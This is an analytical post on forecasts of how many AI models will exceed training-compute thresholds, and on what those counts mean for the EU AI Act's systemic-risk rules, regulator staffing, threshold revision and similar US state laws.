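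The top developers' compute is growing faster than the stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses OpenAI's disclosures of its electrical power capacity to estimate that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a quadrupling each year. More recently, in November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Spending is only a rough guide to compute, since chips get cheaper for their speed over time but rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026.

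Annual compute growth of 4.1 times is about right for the leading companies and too high for everyone else. Using threefold growth from 2024 onwards would make the largest run 0.14 orders of magnitude smaller in 2025 and 0.27 smaller in 2026. At about 15 models per factor of ten in compute, this removes two models in the first year and four in the second. Removing six models makes little difference to the median of 77 above 10^25 FLOP, but six is a quarter of the 24 above 10^26.

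### The share that goes to final training runs

Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of AI compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was probably about 7%. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research $2 billion and all research and development $5 billion. Inference brings the total to $6.8 billion, of which the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5, cost only about $0.5 billion.

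Other companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu used the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers and found that final training runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and would be about 12% without its video models. All these figures are shares of spending, and the shares of computing operations are probably somewhat higher because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

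The gap between 7% and 40% mostly cancels out in the forecast. The implied 2024 training total is 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which at a 40% share puts all the world's AI compute that year at about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI alone had an average of about 250,000 H100 equivalents in 2024, which could perform three times as much at 40% of peak speed. The method's figure for AI compute is therefore well below the world's real compute. It is closer to the training compute of known models, multiplied by a constant that the 40% share then removes.

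Changes in final runs' share of compute do matter, and that share seems to be falling earlier than the forecast assumes. Research and development took nearly three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, it took about half of the company's compute, and inference took the rest. If final runs stayed at the same fraction of research and development, their share of all compute fell by about a third in one year. Kumar and Manning don't reduce the share until 2027. The same drop at every developer would lower the count by two or three models a year.

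Smaller companies, by contrast, might spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs, because a developer that can copy what already works should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's share doesn't, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

### The shift to reasoning models

The forecast also assumes that developers will keep using their growing budgets to train larger models. OpenAI broke that pattern in August 2025 with GPT-5. If GPT-5 had followed the trend of earlier generations, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

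Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the further training that turns a pre-trained model into a finished product. Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found post-training methods that teach models to reason at length, which let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and competitors were catching up.

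This lowers the count mainly at the higher thresholds. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, which is a limit of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A model of that size is well above 10^25 but still below 10^26. The shift could therefore explain why the forecast seems on track at the lower threshold while so few known models exceed 10^26.

The saving may be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and any further increase would noticeably raise the total. Epoch's staff therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of good training data or tasks to practise on. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, but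 Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in September 2026, so there is no public evidence yet of a return to the old trend.

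## Using the forecast to set and run a compute rule

### How many models the EU regulates

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Such a model counts as having systemic risk. Its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above that threshold at the end of 2026, but for now these duties probably apply to the providers of far fewer models.

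The biggest deduction is temporary, because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Epoch AI's list had about 30 such models, so about 45 of the 77 would have to comply already. The older models must also comply from August 2027, unless their providers have withdrawn them by then.

The forecast also includes models that developers release only in China or elsewhere outside the EU, which the Act doesn't cover. But the Act applies wherever the developer is based, and under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, it covers any model offered for download in the EU. It also covers a model that a foreign developer supplies to a firm that builds it into a product for the EU market. If the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the firm takes on the duties instead, so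 the model still counts.

Kumar and Manning weren't sure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose models. Under the Commission's later guidelines, they usually do. The working test is whether a model uses more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Models that can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech or forecasting weather, don't count, however much compute they use. Few of those are likely to come near 10^25 FLOP, so excluding them lowers the forecast count very little.

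If one in five of the 45 newer models never reaches the EU, about 35 had systemic-risk duties at the end of 2026. The one-in-five share is a guess, and the estimate of 35 is also subject to all the uncertainty in the forecast, which has an interval of 51 to 119.

Other adjustments raise the number. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which is normally before the main training run starts. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put the length of such runs at two to six months. The forecast is for 40 new models to be released in 2027, so at the end of 2026 the Commission should also have notifications for 7 to 20 models still in training. Some of those will never be released, and the forecast doesn't count them.

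It also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, and outsiders can't tell how many of these exist. The Act exempts some internal models, but not those with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A company that uses a model above the threshold only in its own systems may therefore have the same duties as one that sells access.

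Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 3.3 × 10^25, more than GPT-4's entire training used. Modifiers therefore add less to the count than Kumar and Manning feared. They thought the rules might reach firms that merely build software around a model. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, or a quarter as much as everything before it, so an outside company doing the same work on a finished model would have stayed under the limit. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP, and this lower limit may matter more because developers disclose so little.

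Article 52(6) of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A complete list would be a better guide than any of these adjustments.

There are fewer providers than models. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In the forecast, 32 new models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028. Counting only new pre-training runs, fifteen providers would each have to release about two models in 2026 and three in 2028 to reach those totals. Five providers would each have to release about six in 2026 and ten in 2028. Fifteen companies could plausibly account for today's models, but many more will be able to afford a 10^25 FLOP run by 2028.

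### Whether the regulator can keep up

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It says its AI Office can demand information and access to models, require providers to reduce risks, fine them up to 3% of global turnover and have a model withdrawn. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

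Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. That is about one person for each new model the forecast expects in 2026, or one for every two models in the cumulative count. The wider safety staff isn't much bigger, since Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

The AI Office's evaluation and compliance units have 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would increase their staff by 56%, while the forecast model count rises by 52% over the same year, from 77 to 117. Keeping pace in 2028 would take about 45 more people, for a total of about 155. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's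 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If the forecast is right, the Office would need roughly that many two years earlier to keep today's ratio of staff to models.

The ratio is only a rough guide to the workload. Providers do most of the testing themselves, and the AI Office prefers to start with informal compliance talks, which can cover several of a company's models at once. But one serious incident can take more time than a dozen routine notifications. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for further details of safety incidents.

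Someone also has to check the compute figures that providers report. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to do this, because the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring providers to estimate compute in two ways, from their hardware and from the model's size and training data, and treating a more than tenfold difference between the estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That would catch gross under-reporting but not borderline cases, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. If developers release about 15 new models a year per factor of ten in compute, roughly nine a year will fall within a factor of two of any given threshold.

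### Keeping the number and lightening the duties

Kumar and Manning suggest that as more models exceed the threshold, governments can either hire more staff and reduce the requirements for less risky models, or remove some models from the rule's scope.

The main argument for leaving the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. A model trained with that much compute in 2028 should be well ahead of GPT-4, so if GPT-4 was worth watching, the 2028 model is too. A fixed threshold also gives companies a number they can plan around.

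The Act already allows some lighter treatment. Risk measures have to be proportionate, and a provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced and so shouldn't count as a systemic risk. The European Commission expects the bar for "high-impact capabilities" to rise as models improve. It will consider benchmark results, including forecast ones, and how far the model is above the compute threshold, but it won't accept an argument that the provider's safeguards have removed the risk. By 2028, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP should have a good case for not being counted as a systemic risk.

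But this replaces one kind of work with another, because the provider has to supply evidence and the Commission has to assess it and give a reasoned decision. If the Commission intends to refuse, it has to hear the provider first. The duties apply in the meantime. If providers contested half of the 48 new models in 2028, the Commission would have to decide a case about every two weeks. Open-source developers would have a particular reason to contest, because they lose their exemption from some documentation duties once a model counts as a systemic risk.

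### Raising the number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the threshold "when necessary" for it to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission can do this by delegated act, without a full new law. Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period to six.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 captures too many older models that probably don't pose systemic risks. These are their own views, not the Commission's. The forecast supports their number reasonably well, since it projects that 17 new models will pass 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Their number also keeps the threshold at about the same fraction of the largest training run as when EU lawmakers agreed on the Act in December 2023. The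 largest model then was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold was a fifth of its compute. A fifth of the compute for Grok 4, now the largest known run, is 10^26 FLOP.

A single increase in the threshold would cut the forecast count at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24, but the count would reach 81 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues therefore propose reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on how many models it captures, what recent models can do and how much more efficient algorithms have become. Because frontier compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, each review would have to allow for a doubling before the next one. They also suggest publishing projected threshold ranges so that developers can plan. In the main text of the study, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, since fixed review dates may be too slow and developers could time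 their releases around them. Under either approach, if Parliament or the Council uses the full six months that the legal procedure allows, frontier compute will have doubled before a new threshold takes effect.

It isn't obvious that the threshold should go up. Article 51(3) names algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons to change it. Better algorithms make smaller runs more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper computing makes large runs more common, so the threshold may need to rise if the aim is to single out the leaders. Erben and colleagues add that society may adapt to a given capability, making it less dangerous than when it was new.

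The strongest objection to 10^26 comes from the shift to reasoning models. GPT-5 may well fall below that level, and a threshold should cover a leading developer's main product. Erben and colleagues think the threshold need not be perfect, because the Commission can still designate such a model individually. But the Commission then has to make the case itself instead of relying on a presumption. Providers must report their compute to two significant figures when they notify the Commission, so it should be able to judge how serious this problem is.

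The study's own forecast is no use for planning staffing. It projects between 25 and 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP from August 2025 to August 2026. Training 2,007 such models would take at least 2 × 10^28 FLOP, more than twice what Kumar and Manning's method allots to all training from 2024 to 2026. A projection can run this high when no compute budget limits it.

The EU doesn't appear to have changed its threshold yet. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission hadn't committed to one, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The official text as of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments to the Act, still has 10^25. As of early December, there was no public sign of a delegated act to change it.

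### Tying the threshold to the frontier

A frontier-connected threshold would avoid repeated decisions. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator looks up the largest amount of compute used to train any existing model every three months. The rule then applies to any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that compute. The table gives their forecast of how many new models the rule would cover each year, as [5th percentile, median, 95th percentile].

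| Distance from the largest run | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 OOM (a factor of about 3) | [11, 16, 21] | [3, 6, 14] | [2, 7, 16] | [3, 8, 15] | [3, 8, 17] |
| Within 1 OOM (a factor of 10) | [23, 31, 39] | [7, 14, 25] | [6, 15, 29] | [7, 16, 31] | [7, 15, 35] |
| Within 1.5 OOM (a factor of about 32) | [36, 46, 60] | [12, 20, 39] | [11, 22, 46] | [11, 24, 50] | [11, 23, 55] |

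From 2025 on, the median forecast for the one-order-of-magnitude threshold stays between 14 and 16 models, with intervals from about 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that, and Kumar and Manning reasonably call the steady count a possible advantage.

However, this constancy comes from the forecast's assumptions. Under the 2.85 / LMS rule, the number of models near the frontier doesn't depend on total compute. The forecast also draws the largest model's share (the LMS) and the allocation gradient *k* from the same ranges every year, so the result can't trend up or down. The number does change with the LMS. For 2024, the LMS is fixed at about 0.1 and the median is 31, twice the later figures. The gradient matters less. Lowering *k* from 1 to 0.6 cuts the top band's share of compute from 90% to 75%, and the number of models in it by about a sixth.

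The LMS could easily change. It would fall if more developers trained at the largest scale, as Kumar and Manning expect, or if the leading developers stopped increasing their largest runs while everyone else caught up. At an LMS of 0.08, the rule would catch about 36 models a year. A frontier-connected threshold keeps rising compute from increasing the number of models caught, but competition among developers can still increase it.

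A threshold set relative to the largest run also requires the regulator to know that run's size. If the true figure is twice the known one, the threshold is half what it should be, and the rule catches four or five extra models a year. Erben and colleagues worry that a leading company could time its disclosures to move the threshold, and that smaller developers wouldn't know in advance whether a planned model would be covered. Linking the threshold to the trend in frontier compute instead of a single model would reduce both problems.

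A deeper objection is that a model's danger may depend on what it can do rather than on how its training compute ranks. Once the largest training run has grown tenfold, in about 20 months, a developer could train a new model with as much compute as today's largest and fall outside the rule. Better algorithms would probably make the new model more capable than today's largest, so if today's frontier models can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, it could too. Kumar and Manning acknowledge this and leave the choice open.

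Whether a compute threshold should be fixed or relative depends on what the rule is for. If the goal is for governments and companies to see new capabilities early and prepare before they spread, a model's rank among other models is the right measure. If the goal is to control every model capable of a particular kind of harm, a relative threshold will miss more and more of them as it rises. The AI Act is closer to a rank-based rule, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A threshold that the Commission updates on a published schedule to follow the trend in frontier compute would therefore fit the law better than a number fixed in 2023. Known dangerous capabilities would then need a separate test.

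### Adding criteria other than compute

The Commission can add capability benchmarks to the Act's criteria by delegated act, and these would catch efficient models that stay under the compute threshold. But test results come too late for early notification, and Erben and colleagues conclude that other measures do worse than compute as a signal before release. After applying the compute threshold, regulators can use tests to clear models it flagged and add models it missed.

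Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They argue that some risks, such as bias, become systemic through wide use, whether or not the model is at the frontier. A reach criterion would cover popular smaller models that a compute threshold misses, but it would add to the regulator's workload and can only be applied once a model has users.

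Rules can also apply to companies. A developer's security and testing procedures usually cover all its models, and the number of large developers grows more slowly than the number of models. The weakness is that a small company can build a very capable model. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, according to Erben and colleagues, when xAI had a cluster of 100,000.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves the heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same compute threshold, as do the safety duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026.

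The forecast's 10^26 figures are now of practical use because of these laws. Kumar and Manning chose that threshold because of the US AI Diffusion Framework, but in May 2025, three weeks after they posted the paper, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it. A fixed threshold of 10^26 will have the same problem as the EU's, but worse, because the median forecast count grows 3.4-fold above 10^26 FLOP between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, compared with 2.1-fold above 10^25. California has partly planned for this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether the legislature should update the law's definitions.
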